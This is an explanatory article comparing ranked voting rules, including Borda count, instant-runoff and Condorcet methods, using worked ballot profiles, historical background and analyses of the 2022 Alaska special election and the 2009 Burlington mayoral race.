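# Ranked voting rules: Borda count, instant-runoff and Condorcet methods compared

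## What does a ranked ballot record, and why do counting rules disagree?

A ranked voting rule picks a winner from ballots on which voters have put the candidates in order. There are three main kinds. The Borda count gives candidates points for their place on each ballot and elects the one with the most points. Instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until someone has a majority. Condorcet methods compare the candidates two at a time and elect anyone who beats all the others. Australia uses instant-runoff voting for parliamentary elections, and Maine and Alaska use it statewide. American baseball writers choose their most valuable players with a modified Borda count. Researchers have also started using ranked rules to choose among answers from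 language models.

These rules can elect different candidates from the same ballots when there are at least three candidates. With only two, every rule above reduces to a majority vote, which is a good choice in that case. *Making Voting Equitable* (Malkevitch, 2022) presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only two-candidate method that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and never harms a candidate for gaining support. No comparably simple result covers elections with three or more candidates.

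### Ballots and profiles

A ranked ballot is one voter's ordering of the candidates. The ballot A>D>E>C>B puts A first and B last. It also gives a preference in each of the ten pairs that the five candidates form (A over D, A over E, D over E and so on). Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and five in 120.

A profile is the full collection of ballots, usually written as a count for each distinct ordering. This leaves out the voters' names, which doesn't matter if every ballot counts equally.

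In most public elections, each voter marks only one name, and the candidate with the most marks wins. This rule, called plurality, also works on ranked ballots if only the first places are counted. The winner need not have a majority. In the 1992 American presidential election, Bill Clinton took 44.9 million votes, George Bush 39.1 million and Ross Perot 19.7 million, so Clinton led with about 43% of the three-way total. Nobody can tell from those ballots how Bush would have done against Clinton alone, because they don't record the second choices of Perot's voters.

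### How similar candidates split a vote

Jean-Charles de Borda, the French mathematician and naval officer behind the Borda count, published a small example of what can go wrong. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, translates it. Twenty-one voters rank three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

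Plurality elects A, with 8 first places to 7 for B and 6 for C, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. Those 13 split their first places between B and C, so neither gets enough to win. If either B or C had not run, the other would have beaten A by 13 to 8.

A spoiler is a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner, so B and C are both spoilers here. Everyday usage is narrower. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, describe a spoiler as a candidate with no real chance of winning who draws more votes from one rival than from the others, and they give Perot and Ralph Nader as famous examples.

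B and C are also clones, meaning that every voter ranks them next to each other. More generally, Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, defines a group of candidates as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. Whether candidates are clones depends only on the ballots, but whether someone is a spoiler also depends on the counting rule, and a rule can resist clones without resisting spoilers. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper proposing a new Condorcet method, treats the two kinds of resistance as separate properties and finds that instant-runoff voting has only the first.

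A pairwise contest compares two candidates by counting how many ballots rank each above the other, ignoring the remaining candidates. A candidate who wins every pairwise contest is the Condorcet winner. In Borda's example, C is the Condorcet winner, beating A and B by 13 to 8 each despite having the fewest first places. An election may have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

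### Fifty-five voters and five winners

A larger profile shows how far the rules can disagree, because each of its five candidates wins under some reasonable method. Writers on voting usually credit the profile to Joseph Malkevitch, a mathematician at York College in New York. It goes back at least to 29 August 1999, the date on a course page, *Who Should Win This Election*, where Malkevitch (1999) listed the ballots and asked readers to name the winner and the method they had used. In the University of Kentucky's exercise *We Have a Winner!*, students must find a reasonable method that elects each candidate in turn.

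| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

A wins under plurality, with 18 first-place votes against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. The other 37 voters all ranked A last.

A two-round runoff adds a final between the two leaders if nobody has a majority of first places. Here a majority is 28 and nobody reaches it, so A and B go through. The 37 voters who did not choose A all prefer B to A, so B wins by 37 to 18. In a public election this would mean a second trip to the polls, which, as Malkevitch points out, costs money and often brings out far fewer voters. With ranked ballots, officials only need to check which finalist is higher on each one. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*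 calls this two-round count an "instant run-off", but most writers now use that name only for the version that eliminates one candidate at a time.

B's 37 to 18 victory is less solid than it looks, because any of A's four rivals would have beaten A by that score. The winner therefore depended on who came second in first-place votes, where B led C by two ballots. Had two of B's supporters put C first instead, C would have reached the final and won. C also beats B head to head, 39 to 16.

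The pairwise table shows all ten contests. Each entry is the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **B** | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 |
| **C** | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 |
| **D** | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 |
| **E** | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – |

E wins all four contests and is the Condorcet winner, but E beats D by only 28 to 27, and one voter changing sides would make D the Condorcet winner. (Malkevitch's printed tally of 37 to 18 for this contest is a misprint; the ballots give 28 to 27.) E has the fewest first places, so E finishes last under plurality and is eliminated immediately in a two-round runoff. Yet no voter ranks E lower than third. Malkevitch's main complaint about runoffs is that they can eliminate candidates like this, who rank high on nearly every ballot but first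 on few.

Instant-runoff voting elects C and the Borda count elects D, so the five rules elect five different winners. A University of Wisconsin course page lists the same five.

| Rule | What it uses | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | A |
| Two-round runoff | First places, then one pairwise contest | B |
| Instant-runoff | First places, recounted after each elimination | C |
| Borda count | Every position on every ballot | D |
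| Any Condorcet method | The winner of each pairwise contest | E |

Most of the explanation is in the middle column. Each rule reduces a profile of five-candidate rankings to one winner, and each discards different information in doing so. Plurality ignores the 37 last-place rankings that make A lose every pairwise contest. A Condorcet method uses all ten pairwise contests, but when one candidate beats all the others it ignores the margins, so E's one-vote win over D counts as much as D's 43 to 12 win over C.

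The profile also shows how loose the technical terms can be. By the definition above, B, C, D and E are all clones of one another, because every ballot ranks A either first or last and therefore never between them. Yet the voters clearly do not regard D and C as interchangeable. Under plurality, C is a spoiler, because removing it gives B ten more first places and B wins by 22 to 18. In the two-round runoff, even the plurality winner, A, is a spoiler. Without A, D and B reach the final and D wins by 29 to 26.

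These numbers aren't typical, because they were chosen to make the rules disagree. Singh's lecture notes end with a similar example, a 100-voter profile in which plurality, Borda, instant-runoff and the Condorcet methods have four different winners, and a two-round runoff picks the fifth candidate. In real elections, the rules usually agree. When Calia and colleagues recounted 521 single-winner elections by five methods, all five agreed in 85.4% of them.

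### What an ordering leaves out

Rankings are ordinal, meaning they record the order of candidates but not how strongly a voter prefers one to another. The 37 voters who put A last would cast the same ballots whether they dread A or think A a good candidate who is slightly worse than four excellent ones. Voters also cannot mark a candidate as unacceptable. Malkevitch (2003), in *Elections Tidbit*, notes that a voter who ranks D>C>B>A cannot add that neither A nor B would be tolerable in office under any circumstances.

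On a cardinal ballot, voters give candidates numbers instead of ranking them. In Malkevitch's version, each voter divides 100 points among the candidates. One voter might split them 90, 9 and 1 among three candidates, and another might split them 35, 33 and 32 in the same order. Their ranked ballots would be identical. Score voting, the simplest rule of this kind, has voters rate every candidate on a fixed scale and elects the one with the highest total.

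Whether ballots record rankings or scores can change the result even with two candidates. Suppose three voters rate A and B from 0 to 10. Two of them give A 6 and B 5, and the third gives A 0 and B 10. On ranked ballots, A wins by two votes to one. On scores, B wins by 20 to 12. Some people will think B should win, since the third voter cares far more about the outcome than the other two. Others will object that one voter overruled a majority by using the ends of the scale. Adding the scores also assumes that one voter's 6 means the same as another's, which nobody can check. Ranked ballots avoid this assumption because they record only the order of preference.

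In approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The ballot separates acceptable candidates from the rest but doesn't record any order within either group.

### From Llull to Condorcet

Both of the main ideas, counting pairwise wins and adding up points, are much older than Borda and Condorcet. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, trace pairwise voting to Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Majorcan theologian who wrote about elections in at least three works. One is a novel, *Blanquerna*, written between 1282 and 1287, in which a convent chooses an abbess. Seven electors compare nine candidates two at a time, 36 pairs in all, and the winner is "the one with the most votes in the most cells". That could mean the most votes added up across the cells, which is the Borda count, or the most cells won, which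 is a Condorcet method. A separate Latin paper, which other scholars date to before 1283, is clearer. Each candidate gets one point for every pairwise contest won, and both get a point for a tie. In a later paper, from 1299, Llull left out some of the comparisons, which McLean and colleagues take as a sign that he never noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle.

Nicholas of Cusa (1401–1464), a German churchman also known as Cusanus, owned the only known copy of that 1299 paper and probably wrote it out himself. McLean and London call him Llull's sole disciple, but for electing the Holy Roman Emperor he proposed giving each candidate one point for a last place, two for the place above, and so on up, with the highest total winning. This is the Borda count, about 350 years before Borda published. A note in the 1959 edition of Cusanus's work says that he copied the scheme from Llull,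 but Hägele and Pukelsheim conclude that it was his own. McLean and colleagues also think he rejected Llull's method on purpose. Their textual evidence is thin, resting heavily on his odd use of the word *syllogismi*, but he had plainly read Llull's paper, and the two rules are different.

McLean and colleagues also find a deeper disagreement between Llull and Cusanus. Llull treated voters as fallible judges of God's will, so a good election was one that found the right answer. Cusanus was dealing with princes who had territories to protect, and for them voting was a way to settle competing interests. A rule that works well for one purpose may not work well for the other.

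In France, Borda took up the problem afresh, writing on it in 1770 and publishing in 1784. The mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a long *Essay* on the probability of majority decisions in 1785. Both belonged to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, where the question had practical importance because the Academy chose new members by voting on ranked lists. Condorcet usually opposed Borda on politics and science, but as the Academy's permanent secretary he arranged for Borda's paper to appear in its proceedings. Later generations forgot the work of both. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, worked the theory out again in the nineteenth century, as did the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. Barnett quotes McLean's count that the theory of voting has been "discovered four times and lost three times".

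## How does the Borda count work, and why do similar candidates distort it?

With m candidates, the Borda count gives m − i points to the candidate in place i on each ballot. For example, with five candidates, first place is worth 4 points, second place 3, and last place 0. Borda, like Cusanus before him, gave one more point for each place, so last place was worth 1. If every voter ranks every candidate, this adds the same amount to each candidate's total and doesn't change the result.

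In the 55-voter profile, D comes first on 9 ballots, second on 18, third on 18 and fourth on 10, which makes 36 + 54 + 36 + 10 = 136 points. E gets 134, C 107, B 101 and A 72, so D wins.

The pairwise table gives the same totals. A candidate in place i stands above m − i others, so each point is one vote in a pairwise contest, and a Borda score is the sum of a candidate's votes in all its contests. D's row in the table reads 37, 29, 43 and 27, which add up to 136. This also shows how D passes E despite losing to E head to head:

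| Contest against | Votes for D | Votes for E | D's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| B | 29 | 33 | −4 |
| C | 43 | 36 | +7 |
| Each other | 27 | 28 | −1 |
| Total | 136 | 134 | +2 |

D wins only because C is running. Nine voters rank D>C>E, and placing C in between gives D a two-point lead over E on each of their ballots instead of one. Only two voters rank E>C>D, which gives E the same extra point on each ballot. Without C, E would have beaten D by 98 to 93, so C is a spoiler despite finishing well behind both.

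### Why a second candidate helps the first

C's effect on D and E was accidental, but a party can produce a similar effect on purpose. Suppose 6 voters rank A>B and 4 rank B>A, so A wins 6 to 4. B's party then nominates a second candidate, B2, whom all ten voters rank directly below B.

| Voters | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | B2 |
| 4 | B | B2 | A |

B now wins with 14 points to A's 12 and B2's 4, although 60% of voters rank A first and no voter's preference between A and B has changed. B's four supporters rank B2 between B and A, which doubles B's lead over A on each of their ballots from one point to two. The other six voters rank B2 below both, so A's lead over B on each of their ballots stays at one point.

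A's party can respond by adding a clone too. A then leads B by two points on six ballots, trails by two on four, and wins by 22 to 18. If each party's voters rank all its candidates first, and everyone ranks the clones in the same order, the party with the larger product of votes and candidates wins. A party with 40% of the vote beats one with 60% if it runs more than one and a half times as many candidates, and a party with 10% needs more than nine times as many to beat one with 90%.

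The Australian economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2004), used a 100-voter version of this example in *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* to argue that the count is unworkable unless someone restricts who can stand. Choosing who can stand would then amount to a first round of voting. The post contains a small error, because at 60 to 40 the minority party only ties when it runs three candidates against two, and it needs a fourth to win. Even so, the parties have no natural point at which to stop adding candidates. By the post's figures, insincere ranking saves the majority's candidate at 60 to 40 but not at 54 to 46.

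Michael Dummett, the Oxford philosopher, was a prominent defender of the Borda count. In a comment under Quiggin's post, Brian Weatherson said from memory that Dummett had suggested allowing each party only one candidate. Weatherson objected that people with the same ideals could set up several parties.

In the later paper *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, Dummett (1998) conceded that the clone example reveals a real defect, though he was not very worried that people would exploit it deliberately. He argued that the defect arises because the count treats every step down a ballot as the same distance, which "imposes a penalty for dissimilarity" on a candidate with no close neighbours. He proposed two corrected scores in which the distance between candidates depends on how dissimilar the voters' rankings show them to be. In his examples, these scores often, but not always, cancel the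 advantage of having a clone, and he questioned whether cancelling it completely would be desirable.

### What the count does well

The Borda count uses every position on every ballot, and the candidate with the highest score also has the best average place. D's average place is 2.53, E's is 2.56 and A's is 3.69. The method favours candidates whom most voters find acceptable over those with a devoted minority of supporters.

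A candidate whom a majority ranks first can also lose under the Borda count, as the clone example shows. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, checked how often this would have happened in 421 American ranked-ballot elections. In 228 of them, a majority ranked one candidate first. Under the version of the count that shares leftover points among unranked candidates, that candidate would have lost only once, in a 2022 Alaska House race where Sarah Vance had 52% of first places but would have lost to Louis Flora. The low rate is reassuring about voters' preferences but doesn't settle the clone objection, because the parties were nominating for instant-runoff elections and had no reason to add clones.

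The Borda count is monotonic because moving the winner up one place on a ballot gives that candidate a point, takes a point from the candidate they pass, and leaves every other total unchanged.

The Borda count also never elects a candidate who loses every pairwise contest. With n voters and m candidates, each contest has n votes, so the average score is n(m − 1)/2, or 110 in the 55-voter profile. A candidate who loses all m − 1 contests gets fewer than n/2 votes in each, so they score below average and cannot win. A Condorcet winner always scores above average but may not finish first, as with E, who has 134 points.

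Finally, the Borda scores of separate electorates add up, so a candidate who wins in both the north and the south also wins when officials merge the ballots. As Maskin (2024) reports in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Peyton Young proved in 1975 that any rule with this property must award points by position if it also treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.

### Other weights for the places

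Many voting rules award points by position. Plurality gives 1 point for first place and none for any other. The choice of weights can decide the election. In an example from the mathematician Donald Saari's *Selecting a voting method* (2022), 15 people choose a drink: six rank milk>wine>beer, five rank beer>wine>milk, and four rank wine>beer>milk. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, then milk scores 6, beer 5 + 4s and wine 4 + 11s. Milk wins when s is below 2/11, and wine wins when s is above it. When s is above 1/4, as in the Borda count, where s = 1/2, the order is the reverse of plurality's.

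Reciprocal-rank scoring gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Nauru uses this rule, known as the Dowdall system, to elect its parliament. The gap between first and second place is ten times the gap between fourth and fifth, so first places count for much more than under Borda. In the 55-voter profile, D still wins with 26.5 points, but A climbs from last to second with 25.4 and E falls to fourth with 24.3.

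With uneven steps, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest can also win, which the Borda count prevents. Fox and Bruyns give a 15-voter example for the weights 4, 2 and 1 that also works for reciprocal ranks. Four voters rank A>B>C, three A>C>B, four B>C>A and four C>B>A. A loses to both B and C by 8 votes to 7. Reciprocal-rank scoring still elects A, with 9.67 points to B's 9 and C's 8.83, while the Borda count elects B.

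Top-heavy weights make clones less effective. In the ten-voter example, reciprocal-rank scoring gives B 7 points however many clones are ranked below B, while A's total falls towards 6 as the clones push A down four of the ballots. A leads 7.33 to 7 with one clone, ties with two and loses with three. Against a single opponent, running clones works only for a party with more than a third of the voters, whereas under Borda any share is enough. The tactic still appears to be worth trying. According to Roland Kun, a member of Nauru's parliament, factions there run "buffer candidates" who aren't expected to win, to lower the totals of their main rivals.

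### Eliminating candidates by Borda score

Two older methods use Borda points to eliminate candidates. Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, proposed in 1882 to drop every candidate with an average score or lower, recount the ballots as if only the others had stood, and repeat. Joseph Baldwin's version, from 1926, drops only the lowest scorer each time.

Nanson's and Baldwin's methods always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Such a candidate still beats every remaining rival after others are removed, so it scores above average in every round and is never eliminated. In the 55-voter profile, Nanson's method drops A, B and C at once because they score below the average of 110, and E then beats D. Baldwin's method drops the same three one at a time, in that order, and E again beats D. In the clone example, both methods eliminate B2 first and then elect A by 6 to 4.

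Nanson's and Baldwin's methods can elect different winners when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 10 voters rank X>Y>Z, 5 rank Y>Z>X and 8 rank Z>X>Y. The Borda scores are X 28, Y 20 and Z 21, with an average of 23. Nanson's method drops both Y and Z because they are below average, so X wins. Baldwin's method drops only Y, the lowest scorer, and Z then beats X by 13 to 10.

Eliminating candidates loses some of the Borda count's advantages. Neither method is monotone, and neither guarantees that a candidate who wins in two separate electorates also wins when the two are combined. Both are also vulnerable to clones in some profiles.

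### Arguments for Borda, and the replies

*The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that favours the method, reports that researchers have moved towards the Borda count in recent years. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, names Dummett and Saari as two of the method's major advocates.

Saari defends Borda partly by counting paradoxes, such as a ranking that reverses when one candidate drops out. Any such paradox possible under Borda is also possible under every other rule that awards points by position, but those rules also allow paradoxes that Borda doesn't. For seven candidates, Saari calculates that plurality allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many as Borda. This is a strong argument for Borda over plurality, but a weaker one against Condorcet methods, which don't award points by position. Counting possible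 paradoxes also doesn't show how often they occur.

Saari's other main argument is that certain sets of ballots should cancel out. Two opposite ballots, such as A>B>C and C>B>A, should produce a tie, and so should a cyclic set, such as A>C>B, C>B>A and B>A>C, in which each candidate holds each place once. According to Saari, only the Borda count fits both intuitions. This account comes from Dana Mackenzie's summary in *SIAM News* in 2000, as quoted on a critic's web page, *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*.

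Two voters rank A>B>C and one ranks B>A>C, so A clearly wins. Six more voters then join, two with each ballot of the cyclic set A>C>B, C>B>A and B>A>C. The Borda count still elects A, with 11 points to B's 10 and C's 6, but B is now the Condorcet winner, beating both A and C by 5 to 4.

Saari argues that the six newcomers cancel out, so A should still win. Supporters of Condorcet methods can accept that opposite ballots cancel, because they add one vote to each side of every pairwise contest. They have no reason to accept it for the cyclic set, because four of the six newcomers prefer B to A. Those four votes should count if an election is about majorities between pairs, but Saari's symmetry argument assumes that it is about candidates' positions.

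Saari also cites Peter Emerson, who has tried voting methods with divided groups and found that only the Borda count and close variants brought them together. This is relevant to a committee looking for a compromise, but Emerson advocates the method, and his groups were already trying to agree.

Harvard economist Eric Maskin defends the Borda count as a way to infer strength of preference from rankings alone. Suppose 45% of voters rank x>z>y and 55% rank y>x>z. Borda elects x. If the 45% move z to the bottom, giving x>y>z, Borda elects y, although no voter has changed their order of x and y. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition forbids this switch. Maskin thinks the switch is reasonable, because a voter who places z between x and y probably sees a wider gap between them than one who ranks them next to each other. He therefore weakens the condition so that the result between two candidates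 may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition along with several mild requirements that nearly all voting rules meet.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuous mass of voters, but later work covers finite electorates. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for more than three candidates. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, prove a version that also requires that small changes in voters' preferences not matter too much. With exactly three candidates, the weakened condition rules out fewer voting rules, and Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy it and other sensible criteria but are still far from Borda.

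Maskin's theorem does not remove the clone problem. He writes that the weakened condition rules out spoilers, but he means candidates who take first places from a rival, as happens under plurality. B2 takes nobody's first place and still changes the winner. His inference about strength of preference also assumes an observer who, before the election, has no reason to treat one candidate differently from another. He defends this assumption by arguing that a society may adopt its voting rule before it knows who will stand. But parties choose their candidates after they know the rule. If B's party nominates B2 to widen the gap between B and A, the wider gap is no evidence that anyone cares more about the choice between A and B.

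## How does instant-runoff voting work, and how can extra support make a candidate lose?

Instant-runoff voting counts ballots in rounds. In each round, each ballot counts as one vote for its highest-ranked remaining candidate, and a candidate with a majority of those votes wins. If nobody has a majority, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate it ranks, and another round begins. A ballot that ranks no remaining candidates stops counting.

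The 55-voter profile takes four rounds:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Round 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | out |
| Round 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | out | |
| Round 4 | 18 | out | 37 | | |

E has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, sending four ballots to B and two to C. D drops out next, and its nine ballots all go to C, their second choice, moving C from third place to first. B, with 16 ballots, drops out third. Those voters prefer E and D to C, but both are already out, so all 16 ballots go to C, which beats A by 37 to 18.

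The first two candidates eliminated are E, the Condorcet winner, and D, the Borda winner. Twelve voters rank E second and 37 rank E third, but a lower ranking counts only after every candidate above it has been eliminated, and E is eliminated before that happens.

The order of elimination depends on the totals for the whole electorate, so officials can't find the winner by combining the winners or runners-up from each precinct. According to the Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022), the state drops one candidate per round, settles ties by lot, and publishes a separate count for each precinct for information only.

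### What the method does well

Under instant-runoff, clones don't split the vote. In Borda's 21-voter example, which A wins under plurality, C drops out, all six of C's ballots go to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8. The same holds for any group of clones. Nobody ranks an outsider between them, so when one drops out, its votes go to another clone still in the race. Adding clones doesn't help a party either. In the ten-voter example where nominating B2 won the Borda count for B, B2 has no first places and drops out, and A wins by 6 to 4.

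A candidate whom a majority ranks first wins immediately. If a majority ranks the same few candidates above everyone else, one of those candidates must win, because the majority's ballots count for members of that group as long as any remain. A could not win in the 55-voter profile because 37 voters ranked all four other candidates above A.

Ranking a second choice under instant-runoff also never hurts a voter's first choice, because the ballot counts for the second only after the first has been eliminated. Under the Borda count, by contrast, moving a strong rival from last to second place gives that rival points, which may be enough to defeat the voter's favourite.

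McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, add two more guarantees. Instant-runoff never elects the candidate with the fewest first places, and, ties aside, it never elects a candidate who loses every pairwise contest, since the winner must beat somebody in the final. But it can elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score. In their 19-voter example, six voters rank A>B>C, eight B>C>A, four C>A>B and one C>B>A. C is eliminated first and A then beats B by 10 to 9, although A's Borda score is 16, against 23 for B and 18 for C. McCune and Wilson find such results uncommon.

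### The Alaska special election of August 2022

Don Young, who had held Alaska's only seat in the US House for half a century, died in March 2022. Forty-eight people entered the primary for the rest of the term, and the top four went through. One of them withdrew, which left Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, compiled the full profile from the state's ballot records:

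| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first places and dropped out. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

The same ballots show that Begich would have beaten either opponent alone. Against Peltola, Begich has 53,810 first places plus the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked Begich second, which makes 87,859. Peltola has 75,799 plus 3,652, or 79,451. Against Palin, Begich wins by 101,217 to 63,618. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, worked through the ballots independently and got the same figures. (A later survey, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked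 Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, prints 93,052 to 79,558 for Begich against Peltola. That is a slip, since the survey's own table, which differs from the official count by a few dozen ballots, gives 87,888 to 79,446.)

Clelland notes that the official round-by-round report was not enough to identify the Condorcet winner, because it left out the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's voters. Among those voters who gave a second choice, about nine in ten chose Begich.

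Palin was therefore a spoiler, because she lost to both rivals head to head and Begich would have won without her in the race. Instant-runoff's resistance to clones didn't help the Republicans, because Begich and Palin weren't clones. If every voter had ranked them next to each other, one would have received the other's votes and won with about 60%, but 19,119 voters ranked Peltola between them.

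Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, complained that 60% of voters had put a Republican first and a Democrat had won. Vanderklipp (2026), in *From Peltola to Begich, Ranked Choice Voting Delivered What Alaskans Wanted*, replies that many of Begich's supporters didn't like Palin: half ranked her second, 29% chose Peltola and 21% chose nobody. That is a good answer to Cotton, and to Palin, who made the same complaint, because a majority of voters with a preference between the two wanted Peltola. But it doesn't establish the claim in the title, because it uses only the second choices of Begich's voters.

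### Losing by gaining votes

Peltola could beat Palin but not Begich, so the result depended on which Republican finished third. Palin led Begich by 5,163 first places. Anything that removed that lead without also giving Peltola a lead over Begich would have changed the winner. Graham-Squire and McCune describe two ways this could have happened:

| | Actual count | 6,000 Palin-only voters switch to Peltola>Palin | 5,400 Palin>Begich>Peltola voters stay home |
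|---|---|---|---|
| Begich, first places | 53,810 | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Palin, first places | 58,973 | 52,973 | 53,573 |
| Peltola, first places | 75,799 | 81,799 | 75,799 |
| Drops out | Begich | Palin | Palin |
| Final | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 85,451 | Begich 82,459, Peltola 79,451 |

The middle column shows a failure of monotonicity, because Peltola loses the election after gaining 6,000 first places and losing none. The new votes come from Palin, who now finishes third, so Peltola faces Begich in the final and loses. The same happens if anywhere from 5,164 to 8,407 voters switch. With fewer, Palin stays at least level with Begich, and with more, Peltola has enough votes to match or beat Begich.

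It matters that these voters had ranked only Palin. If 6,000 people who voted Palin>Begich>Peltola had moved Peltola to the top, Palin would still have been eliminated first, but Begich would have lost 6,000 votes in the final round and Peltola would have won.

The last column shows a no-show paradox, in which a group of voters gets a better result by not voting. The 5,400 voters rank Peltola last. Their votes keep Palin ahead of Begich, which helps elect Peltola, but if they stay home, their second choice, Begich, wins. The limits are again 5,164 and 8,407, because each absence takes one vote from Begich in the final, just as each switch gave Peltola one.

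Instead of staying home, these voters could have ranked Begich first. Foley and Maskin (2025) estimate that Begich would have won if 3% of the electorate had done this, but in the profile 2,582 voters, or 1.4%, would have been enough. Each such voter takes a vote from Palin and gives one to Begich, which narrows the gap by two votes instead of one.

Monotonicity can also fail in the other direction, when a losing candidate would have won with less support. In a 2020 election for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the last three candidates were Engardio with 14,119 votes, Melgar with 11,652 and Nguyen with 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Engardio would have won if 800 voters who ranked Engardio>Nguyen>Melgar had put Nguyen first instead. Melgar would then have finished third, and Engardio would have beaten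 Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363. By these figures, changing between 798 and 802 ballots in this way would have made Engardio win.

With margins that narrow, nobody could plan such a result, and Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that voters would ever try. They also find few American elections in which either failure was possible. Fox and Bruyns reply that the cause need not be strategy, because a debate, an endorsement, a scandal or negative advertising can also move a few thousand votes. Suppose that 6,000 Alaskans had meant to vote Peltola>Palin but changed their minds in the last week and ranked only Palin. Peltola would have won because she lost their support, and the ballots would not show it. Monotonicity failures are hard to exploit, but it seems better to judge them by unplanned shifts like this one, which mean that a campaign can lose because it persuaded more voters.

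Alaskans voted again in November 2022, with the same three candidates and a Libertarian. Although Palin's supporters had seen the result of ranking her first in the previous election, she again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. This time, her lead over him did not affect who won. Clelland calculates that Peltola would have beaten Begich with 55.4% and did beat Palin with 55.0%, so the instant-runoff winner was also the Condorcet winner.

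### Burlington, 2009

The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, went wrong in much the same way. FairVote's *Some Analysis of the 2009 Burlington IRV Election* gives first-choice totals of 2,951 for Kurt Wright, a Republican, 2,585 for Bob Kiss, the Progressive mayor, and 2,063 for Andy Montroll, a Democrat. When only these three remained, Montroll was third and was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,313 to 4,061. *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) tallies the pairwise contests from the city's records. Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664, so Wright was a spoiler.

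Monotonicity failed here too. If 750 of Wright's voters had moved Kiss to first place (450 who ranked only Wright and 300 who ranked Kiss second), Wright would have finished third and Kiss would have lost to Montroll. The city repealed instant-runoff voting in 2010 and voted in 2021 to bring it back.

### Should first choices count for more?

Some defenders of the method accept all of this and still think Peltola was the right winner. They think a candidate should need a solid base of voters who want that candidate most, not just wide acceptance as a second choice. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a criterion called core support. Two of its four authors work for FairVote, which campaigns for the method.

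Core support compares candidates in pairs, as Condorcet methods do, but leaves out voters who prefer a third "major" candidate to both. A third candidate is major if they finish above at least one of the two in the instant-runoff order. In Alaska, that order was Peltola, Palin, Begich. Palin is major in the contest between Peltola and Begich, so voters who prefer her to both don't count, and Peltola wins by 75,799 to 53,810. Begich is minor in the contest between Peltola and Palin, so his voters do count.

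The justification is freedom of association. Parties can keep outsiders from voting in their primaries, and by the same reasoning Peltola's supporters should have no say in which Republican is stronger. Hyman and colleagues also think it appropriate for voters who oppose Donald Trump to choose a candidate without interference from his supporters. On this view, the monotonicity failure is a flaw worth accepting. When Peltola takes enough votes from Palin, Palin becomes a minor candidate, and her remaining voters get to choose between Peltola and Begich.

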